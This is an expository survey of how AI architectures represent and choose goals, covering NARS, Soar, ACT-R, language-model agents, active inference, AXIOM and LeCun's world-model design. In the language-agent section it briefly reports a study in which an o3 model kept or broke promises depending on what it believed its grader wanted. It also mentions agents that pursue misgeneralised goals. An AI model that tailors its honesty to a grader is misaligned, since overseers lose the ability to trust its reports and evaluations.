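Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) treats choosing a goal as a kind of reasoning. Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. NARS is therefore designed to work even when it lacks relevant facts or the time to consider all the facts it has.

It attaches two numbers to every belief. Frequency is the share of the evidence that is positive. Confidence is w/(w + 1), where w is the amount of evidence. If the lift has come 9 times out of 10, the belief that it will come has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. Wang combines the two into an expectation, which starts at 0.5 when there is no evidence:

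$$e = c\,(f - 0.5) + 0.5$$

This gives the lift an expectation of about 0.86. A service lift that has been called only once, and came, has a frequency of 1 but a confidence of just 0.5, so its expectation is 0.75.

In NARS, a goal is a statement that the system tries to make true, and its desire value has the same two parts as a belief's truth value. A user supplies the first goals, and the system derives others by reasoning backwards. If a robot has the goal of delivering a parcel, and a belief that going to room 12 and handing it over will achieve that, it derives the goal of being in room 12, and from that the goal of taking the lift. Each derived goal inherits a degree of desire that depends on how certain the connecting belief is. If several goals bear on the same statement, NARS pools their desire values. Wang accepts that a derived goal can persist after the goal that produced it is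 gone, so a NARS robot could in principle keep pursuing keys for their own sake, like the agents trained by Langosco and colleagues.

In a standard comparison, NARS uses no reward. Beikmohammadi and Magnusson (2023), in *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning*, tested a version of NARS called ONA (OpenNARS for Applications) against Q-learning, a basic model-free method that keeps a table of the return it expects from each action in each situation. The Q-learner received each task's rewards, while ONA received only a signal that it had reached the goal when it finished a task.

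The comparison covered seven tasks, with ten runs of 100,000 steps for each method on each task. Q-learning did better on three tasks: walking along a cliff, driving a taxi and playing Flappy Bird. ONA did better on the other four, all versions of a game in which the agent must cross a frozen lake without falling through a hole. In the slippery versions, the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side. ONA could solve these versions, but Q-learning could not do so reliably.

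Beikmohammadi and Magnusson conclude that NARS could be a viable substitute for reinforcement learning, particularly where actions have uncertain results. Their comparison doesn't fully support this, because the advantage of ONA, the version of NARS they tested, may come from how it explores rather than how it represents goals. Their Q-learner explored less over time, on the same schedule for every task. The lake task gives a reward only at the far side, so a learner that stops exploring before it gets there has nothing to learn from. ONA also tries random actions, but continues until it has found reliable predictions. Beikmohammadi and Magnusson acknowledge that different settings might have helped Q-learning, but they think that tuning an algorithm for each task defeats the purpose of a general learner.

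In the cliff task, the Q-learner received a penalty of 1 for each step and 100 for falling off. ONA doesn't use reward, so it received neither penalty, and its only reason to avoid the edge was that a fall delayed success. Someone could give NARS a second goal of staying off the cliff, with its own desire value, but expressing such trade-offs through goals takes more work than using a reward function, which states them in a single number. In Flappy Bird, the Q-learner did better than ONA with less information. ONA received two separate measurements of the bird's position, while the Q-learner received only their sum, which can be the same for different positions.

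When goals change, ONA's beliefs about the effects of actions remain useful, which is the usual advantage of a model-based method. *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (Eberding, 2022) tested a similar situation using the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Each learner practised one version of the task, then a changed version, then the original again. Only NARS did about as well on the original task the second time as the first. That is some evidence that NARS resists the forgetting that Sutton hopes to fix in neural networks, but balancing a pole is a very small task.

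### How far the architectures have come

Soar has the strongest record as a working system. In the 1990s, TacAir-Soar and a companion program for helicopters used thousands of handwritten rules to fly every type of US tactical air mission in military simulations. A more recent Soar agent, Rosie, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles from instructions in restricted English. It can learn a game's goal, legal moves and special vocabulary in one teaching session, which no method based purely on trial and error could match. ACT-R's successes are mostly in psychology and education. Psychologists use it to predict how long people take to do a task and what mistakes they make, and it inspired tutoring software for school algebra.

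Laird rates Soar on fifteen abilities that a human-like agent should have. He gives it eight passes, five partial passes and two failures, which are for a sense of self and common sense. He adds that a harsher judge might call many of the passes partial, because an ability that works in a few agents may not work across all tasks. After 40 years of work on Soar, he feels that it still lacks essential elements, above all the ability to start from a little innate knowledge and become competent at a wide range of tasks on its own. Rosie, a Soar agent, doesn't get very far without close human guidance.

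Deep learning is far ahead in these areas. Language models handle unrestricted language and store an enormous number of ordinary facts. DreamerV3 learned many of its tasks from images, while Soar has no built-in way to learn perceptual categories. In 2022, a project to make a single Soar agent learn Atari games was at an early stage, and Laird's group hoped the agent would learn orders of magnitude faster than deep reinforcement learning. Mikeda and Goertzel describe their design as a synthesis, not a complete working system.

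These weaknesses concern where an agent's knowledge comes from much more than how it manages its goals, so they don't show that impasses or competing needs are a bad way to choose what to do. But it is hard to tell how well these methods work when an architecture depends on people to write its rules, because its agents seldom face a situation that its designers haven't prepared them for.

### Language models with memories and tools

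Engineers have also used language models as a source of knowledge for such architectures. A language model alone turns text into more text. To make an agent, engineers surround it with a program that stores information, calls tools and prompts the model for the next action. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), Sumers and colleagues drew on Soar and similar systems to propose a general design for these agents, known as CoALA.

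A CoALA agent has a working memory for the current task and long-term memories for facts, experiences and skills. Its actions are either internal, such as retrieving a memory or reasoning, or external, such as sending a command to a robot. The agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out, then repeats the cycle. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) describes the language model in this scheme as a probabilistic production system. The model behaves as if it contained a vast number of if-then rules (productions) like those in Soar, each with some probability of firing on a given text.

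A CoALA version of the delivery robot would store its goal as the sentence "Take the parcel to room 12 and keep out of the laboratory." The program would retrieve the floor plan, add the battery level and prompt the language model for possible routes. After prompting the model again to rate them, it would send the best route to the motors and record the result. The robot could plan around a broken lift even if its designers had not anticipated one, because the model's training text includes a great deal about lifts.

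This is a cognitive architecture by Laird's definition, provided that the memories and the cycle stay the same from task to task. But the architecture has much less control over which option is chosen than Soar does. A Soar rule that rejects the laboratory always removes it from the options, whereas the sentence in the language agent's memory only makes the model less likely to propose it, unless the designers add a separate check. Soar also registers an impasse when its knowledge doesn't settle a choice. A language model usually produces an answer whether or not it has a good basis for one, so the program needs another way to detect that the agent is stuck.

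Mikeda and Goertzel also criticize agents that imitate motivation. In Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of characters in a small town, the characters' apparent goals come from a language model's conclusions about their memories. A later system called D2A gives its agents desires, but describes those desires to the model in text. They object that neither system has lasting needs outside the model that constrain an agent's choices. That is a fair description of both systems, but there is little evidence so far that adding such needs makes an agent behave better.

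Reward affects these agents mainly when developers train the model, before anyone assembles the agent. That training influences which actions the model proposes and how it rates them, so the agent may have tendencies that conflict with the goal in its memory. The late copy of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied kept or broke a promise depending on what it believed its grader wanted. If such a model ran a CoALA agent, the written goal could be "be honest" while the model rated options by how a grader would score them, so reading the goal would not reveal how the agent would act.

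A language agent is a cognitive architecture built around a network partly trained by reward, and its goals exist in both the architecture and the network. Some researchers try to keep the choice of action outside the network. By 2022, the Soar group was working on how to prompt language models to help an agent learn new tasks. In *NL2GenSym* (2025), a language model turns ordinary language into Soar rules, which propose operators such as filling or emptying a container and mark some as better than others. Soar's fixed procedure then selects an operator, and a person can inspect every preference that led to the selection. Mikeda and Goertzel also use a language model to suggest actions, but choose among them with a scoring formula. In both designs, the model can still introduce a bad rule or leave out the best option, so the tendencies it acquired in training still affect what the agent does.

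| Design | How it represents a goal | Where goals come from | How it settles conflicts | Where reward enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soar | A structure in working memory; a substate serves as a subgoal | Instructions, memory, rules and impasses | Preferences, then reasoning in a substate | Adjusts numbers that count only when other preferences don't decide |
| ACT-R | The contents of the goal buffer | The model's builder, or rules that change the buffer | The matching rule with the highest utility after noise | Adjusts the utility of every rule used since the last reward |
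| Psi and MicroPsi | A situation that would satisfy an urge | Needs that have fallen below their targets | Strength of urge times chance of success, with a bonus for the current goal | Satisfying a need has the role of reward |
| Mikeda and Goertzel's design | Weighted goals linked to conversational needs | Designers' weights, changing needs and two overgoals | A blend of a fast response and a weighted score | No separate reward; the agent learns from changes in its needs |
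| NARS | A statement with a degree of desire | Users, and inference from other goals | Pooled desire values and the highest expectation | None required; reaching a goal counts as an event |
| Language-model agents | Text in the prompt or memory, plus tendencies in the network | Users, developers, the model's own plans and its training | Mostly the model's own ratings, sometimes with outside checks | Mainly in training the model beforehand |

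## Designs that judge outcomes while planning: active inference and LeCun's proposal

In both active inference and Yann LeCun's proposed architecture, an agent predicts where its possible plans would lead, scores the predictions against its goal and carries out the plan with the best score. A network trained by policy gradients can choose an action without using a goal, because past rewards have already made some actions more likely than others. Supporters of the two designs contrast them with reinforcement learning, but the scores have a lot in common with reward.

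### Goals as expected observations

Active inference comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. Roughly, the principle holds that anything that keeps itself in existence must avoid surprising observations, as a fish must avoid finding itself on land. The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability, which is also the loss in pretraining. An agent usually can't calculate its surprise exactly, so it lowers an upper limit on that surprise, called the variational free energy. In perception, the agent does this by adjusting its beliefs to fit what it observes while changing them as little as possible.

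To act, the agent also needs goals. Active inference represents these as probabilities for future observations, with higher probabilities for the observations the agent wants. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) explain in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that the agent assumes it will achieve its goals and works out which actions would most probably have led there. It still needs to predict what each plan would bring without letting its goals bias the prediction. Otherwise, an agent that wanted to be warm would expect to be warm wherever it went.

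The agent scores a plan π by its expected free energy, and a lower score is better:

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}[\ln \tilde{p}(o)] - \mathbb{E}[\text{information gain}]$$

Here o is an observation the plan might bring, p̃(o) is its preferred probability, and 𝔼 is the average over the agent's actual predictions. The information gain measures how much the observation would change the agent's beliefs about facts it can't observe directly.

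Suppose an agent out on a cold night has a preference of 0.7 for feeling warm and 0.3 for feeling cold. If it stays by a stove, it will certainly be warm, which scores −ln 0.7, or 0.36. It could also enter a hut where a faulty heater is equally likely to blow warm or cold air. Feeling cold scores −ln 0.3, or 1.20, so the hut scores the average of 0.36 and 1.20, which is 0.78. The agent stays by the stove because it chooses the option with the lower score.

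Now suppose there are two huts, one always heated and the other never, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If it enters one, it is again equally likely to be warm or cold, but either way it learns which hut is heated. Learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true lowers the score by ln 2, or 0.69, from 0.78 to 0.09. The agent leaves the stove to explore, even if it will never use what it learns. An agent rewarded only for warmth would explore only if it expected the knowledge to bring more warmth later.

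Stronger preferences make the agent less likely to explore. If its preferences are 0.9 for warm and 0.1 for cold, staying by the stove scores 0.11 and exploring scores 0.51. The lower score wins, so the agent stays where it is. At 0.8 and 0.2, the two plans tie.

### When log preference equals reward

A designer can set the logarithm of each preference equal to a reward. The reward is then −0.36 for warmth and −1.20 for cold, and minimising the expected free energy means maximising expected reward plus a bonus for information. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the agent's choices. Doubling both rewards would make no difference to an ordinary reward maximiser, but here it doubles the weight of reward relative to information, which in the example would keep the agent by the stove.

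*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) works out when an active inference agent would choose the same actions as a perfect reward maximiser. It gives each situation a preferred probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is the situation's reward and β sets how strongly the agent prefers rewarding situations. As β grows without limit, all the preferred probability goes to the most rewarding situations, and the rest of the formula the agent uses to choose actions only breaks ties.

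Even then, the standard version of active inference is guaranteed to be optimal only when the agent plans a single step ahead. It scores sequences of actions fixed in advance, so it doesn't allow for the agent reacting to what it finds. Suppose the delivery robot's recipient is equally likely to be in the left or the right office. If the robot goes through the lobby, it will see which office is lit and can turn that way. It could instead leave the parcel with a porter, who delivers seven parcels in ten. "Lobby, then left" and "lobby, then right" each succeed half the time, so a robot using the standard version leaves the parcel with the porter, although going through the lobby and turning towards the lit office would always succeed.

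A later version, called sophisticated inference, corrects this. It starts from the last decision, finds the best action for every situation the robot might be in, and works backwards to the present. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this method is optimal over any finite number of steps. If several plans bring equal reward, the agent picks one that leaves it more options later. The proofs assume that the agent already knows how its world works and what is rewarding, and that it can calculate its beliefs exactly, which real agents can seldom do.

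At ordinary values of β, the agent behaves less like a reward maximiser. If nothing in the world is hidden, the expected free energy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) between the probabilities the agent predicts and those it prefers. With preferences of 0.7 for warmth and 0.3 for cold, certain warmth scores 0.36 and an even gamble scores 0.09. A gamble with a 70 per cent chance of warmth scores 0, the lowest possible score, so the agent chooses it over certain warmth.

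No reward that depends only on warmth and cold could produce that choice, because the average reward of a gamble can't exceed the reward of its best outcome. But a reward function can also depend on the action. A designer could give each action a reward equal to minus its distance score, and sophisticated inference would then maximise the sum of these rewards. So a reward function can describe even this agent, but the function is unusual because it depends on how likely the outcomes were as well as on what happened. It would therefore change whenever the agent revised its model of the world.

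Da Costa and colleagues cite evidence that people also explore and keep their options open, and conclude that people do not purely maximise reward. They concede that this behaviour is compatible with wanting reward, since exploring usually brings more of it in the long run. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would need a case like the two huts, where the information is useless.

### Where the curiosity comes from

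Engineers often add a bonus for exploration to a reward function simply because it works. Supporters of active inference say their theory needs no such bonus, because curiosity follows from minimising free energy. This would be an advantage for the theory, but Millidge and his co-authors deny that curiosity follows in this way.

Millidge and colleagues extend the ordinary free energy to future observations in what they consider the natural way, and the information gain comes out with the opposite sign. An agent that minimised this quantity would pursue its preferences while exploring as little as possible. The expected free energy is the same quantity minus the information gain. Without that subtraction, entering one of the two huts scores 0.78 again and the agent stays by the stove. They conclude that the information term is present "by construction", much like the engineers' bonus.

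They don't think this makes the term useless, and they propose another way to justify it. An agent could minimise the difference between the future it predicts and the future it wants, where each future includes hidden facts as well as observations. This produces the same information term and also pushes the agent towards situations where it is unsure what it will observe.

In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues ask whether a single definition of expected free energy can yield all four formulas that researchers use for it. They consider two candidates. The first yields all four, including the one with information gain, but nobody has yet justified it rigorously. The second has a justification but yields only two of the formulas, neither of which includes information gain.

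Champion and colleagues also show that a designer who wants preferences about both hidden facts and observations can't always choose the two independently. Suppose a hut is either heated or unheated, and an unreliable thermometer reads "warm" 60 per cent of the time in a heated hut and 40 per cent in an unheated one. The designer wants the agent to expect "warm" 80 per cent of the time. No preference about the hut can produce this, since even certainty that it is heated gives only 60 per cent. Solving for the required probabilities gives 2 for heated and −1 for unheated, which are impossible. Champion and colleagues stress that working active inference agents still exist, because a designer can state preferences about either hidden facts or observations.

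### AXIOM and DreamerV3

For years, researchers mostly tried active inference on small problems, building a separate model for each. *AXIOM* (2025) describes a more general agent that learns to play simple video games from screen images. Several of its developers work at VERSES, a company with a commercial interest in active inference. One of them, Alexander Tschantz, had also co-written the criticism of the expected free energy.

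AXIOM contains no neural network. It divides each image into objects, sorts the objects into types, and describes their movement with simple motions such as falling or bouncing. Another part of the model learns how objects affect each other and when rewards arrive. When the agent sees something its model explains badly, it adds a new component. Every 500 frames, it looks for components it can merge. Merging can turn several memories of losing points when a ball hit the bottom of the screen into a general expectation that a ball landing there will lose points.

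Unlike DreamerV3, AXIOM searches before every action. It simulates up to 512 possible futures and scores them by reward and information gain. Like a model-based reinforcement learner, it receives rewards and learns to predict them.

The developers compared the two on ten games, with only 10,000 steps of play in each. The scores below are total rewards, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without the information term | DreamerV3 |
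|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −55 |

AXIOM did better than DreamerV3 in seven games, equally well in one and worse in two. The paper's claim that AXIOM's results were "higher, or on par" in every game overstates its performance, particularly in Cross. But AXIOM's lead in Gold and Hunt is very large. It also used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with DreamerV3's 420 million, and took about a twelfth as long to update its model at each step.

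The middle column shows that removing the information term raised the average score in eight of the ten games. This is awkward for active inference, because that term distinguishes AXIOM's objective from plain reward maximisation. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but the improvements in Cross and Drive are hard to attribute to chance. *AXIOM* explains that the term can draw the agent towards informative situations in which it loses points. The term may help more in longer games, where the agent has more time to use what it learns.

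A more likely reason for AXIOM's success is that its designers built in the assumption that the world consists of objects that move smoothly and sometimes collide. They also designed the games, which consist of plain coloured shapes that behave this way. DreamerV3 has to learn about objects from scratch, and in games where it seemed no better than chance after 10,000 steps, it improved with more practice. AXIOM's developers acknowledge that they supplied the key assumptions by hand, and they leave Atari games and Minecraft, where DreamerV3 has already succeeded, for future work. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the right built-in knowledge speeds up learning, but poor evidence that an agent needs a different kind of goal.

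### LeCun's architecture

LeCun, who had compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake, set out his design in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022). The design has a perception module, a world model, a short-term memory, a cost module, an actor that proposes actions, and a configurator that sets up the other modules for each task.

The cost module computes a single number that measures the agent's discomfort. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, it has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, so learning can't change it. It measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a breach of a built-in rule of behaviour. VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* compares intrinsic costs to hunger, thirst, pain and fear. The other part, the critic, learns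 from experience to predict future intrinsic cost.

Suppose the delivery robot's intrinsic cost is 1 for each step with an undelivered parcel and 20 for a collision, and the robot simulates three steps ahead. For the main corridor, the steps add up to 3 and the critic predicts a further 4 from where the robot would end up, for a total of 7. For the crowded canteen, the steps also add up to 3, but a 30 per cent chance of a collision adds 6 and the critic predicts a further 1, for a total of 10, so the robot takes the corridor.

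With only two routes, the robot can compare totals. Long sequences of movements offer too many possibilities to compare, so LeCun makes every module differentiable. The agent can then calculate how a small change to each planned action would alter the predicted cost, and improve the plan step by step. This is much like training a network, except that the algorithm adjusts the actions instead of the parameters.

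LeCun doesn't expect the agent to plan everything. Once it has planned a task often enough, it can train a policy to produce the same actions directly, so that it acts from habit.

### A picture as the goal

Meta has built and tested part of this design. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that learns from video by predicting an abstract description of the hidden parts rather than every pixel. This lets it ignore details nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the model trained on more than a million hours of internet video.

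Video alone doesn't show a robot what its own movements will do, so the researchers trained a second version, V-JEPA 2-AC, on about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. The recordings had no labels for what the arms were trying to do or whether they succeeded. Given a movement, the model predicts how the description of the scene will change.

A person sets the goal by giving the robot a picture of the result, such as a cup in a new place. The robot predicts the results of many sequences of movements and compares the description of each predicted result with the description of the picture. The difference between them is the cost. The robot makes the first movement of the sequence with the lowest cost, then looks again and plans again. Robot arms using this method picked up and moved objects in places that were not in the training data, without any reward or task-specific practice. Meta reported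 success rates of 65 to 80 per cent for picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them down in the right place.

V-JEPA 2's results are good evidence that a robot can plan with a model learned almost entirely by watching, but they don't test the rest of LeCun's proposal. People supplied the goals and, for longer tasks, pictures of the intermediate stages, so the robot didn't have to work out that it must grasp a cup before moving it. It also had no hunger or pain, and no critic to predict them. LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to develop world models. V-JEPA 2 was Meta's work, so its results don't show what his company has achieved.

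### A cost and a negative reward

Mathematically, a cost is a reward with its sign changed. The delivery robot's plans had costs of 7 and 10, and a robot that maximised rewards of −7 and −10 would make the same choice. Minimising intrinsic cost over the long run is the same as maximising a return, and LeCun's critic is a value function. His "discomfort" closely resembles the drive in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, where keeping the drive low and maximising reward are equivalent.

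Whether an agent rests once it is comfortable or always wants more does not depend on whether its objective is called a "cost" or a "reward". A designer can give a reward a maximum, just as a cost can have a minimum of zero. An agent with no discomfort today may also work hard to prevent discomfort tomorrow, for instance by gathering far more fuel than it needs.

The difference in learning is larger, at least compared with model-free methods. V-JEPA 2 learned how objects move without any reward, while a policy gradient learns nothing from unrewarded experience. But DreamerV3, which is a reinforcement learner, also gets much of its knowledge from predicting images. And LeCun's critic has to learn from past costs, just as other value functions learn from past rewards.

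The main practical advantage of these designs is that their goals are easy to change. V-JEPA 2's robot needs only a new picture to get a new goal. If the preferences of the agent by the stove are swapped, so that cold gets 0.7 and warmth 0.3, staying there scores 1.20 instead of 0.36, and the agent has a reason to leave at once. The salt-depleted rats changed their behaviour just as suddenly. A network trained by policy gradients to seek warmth would normally need more training, unless it had learned to take its goal as an input.

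This flexibility comes from having an explicit goal and a model to apply it to, so model-based reinforcement learning can have it too. An agent becomes less flexible as it relies more on learned estimates of value. If a robot can imagine only three steps ahead and the recipient is twenty steps away, the critic has to estimate the cost of the other seventeen. If a designer changes the costs after the critic is trained, it will keep predicting the old ones for a while.

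Reading the intrinsic cost wouldn't fully reveal what such a robot would pursue, because its critic could have learned to favour the wrong outcome, much as the coin agent did. The planner also depends on how the model describes the world, as *V-JEPA 2* acknowledges. If the description leaves out whether a cup is cracked, a cracked cup in the right place has the same cost as an intact one.
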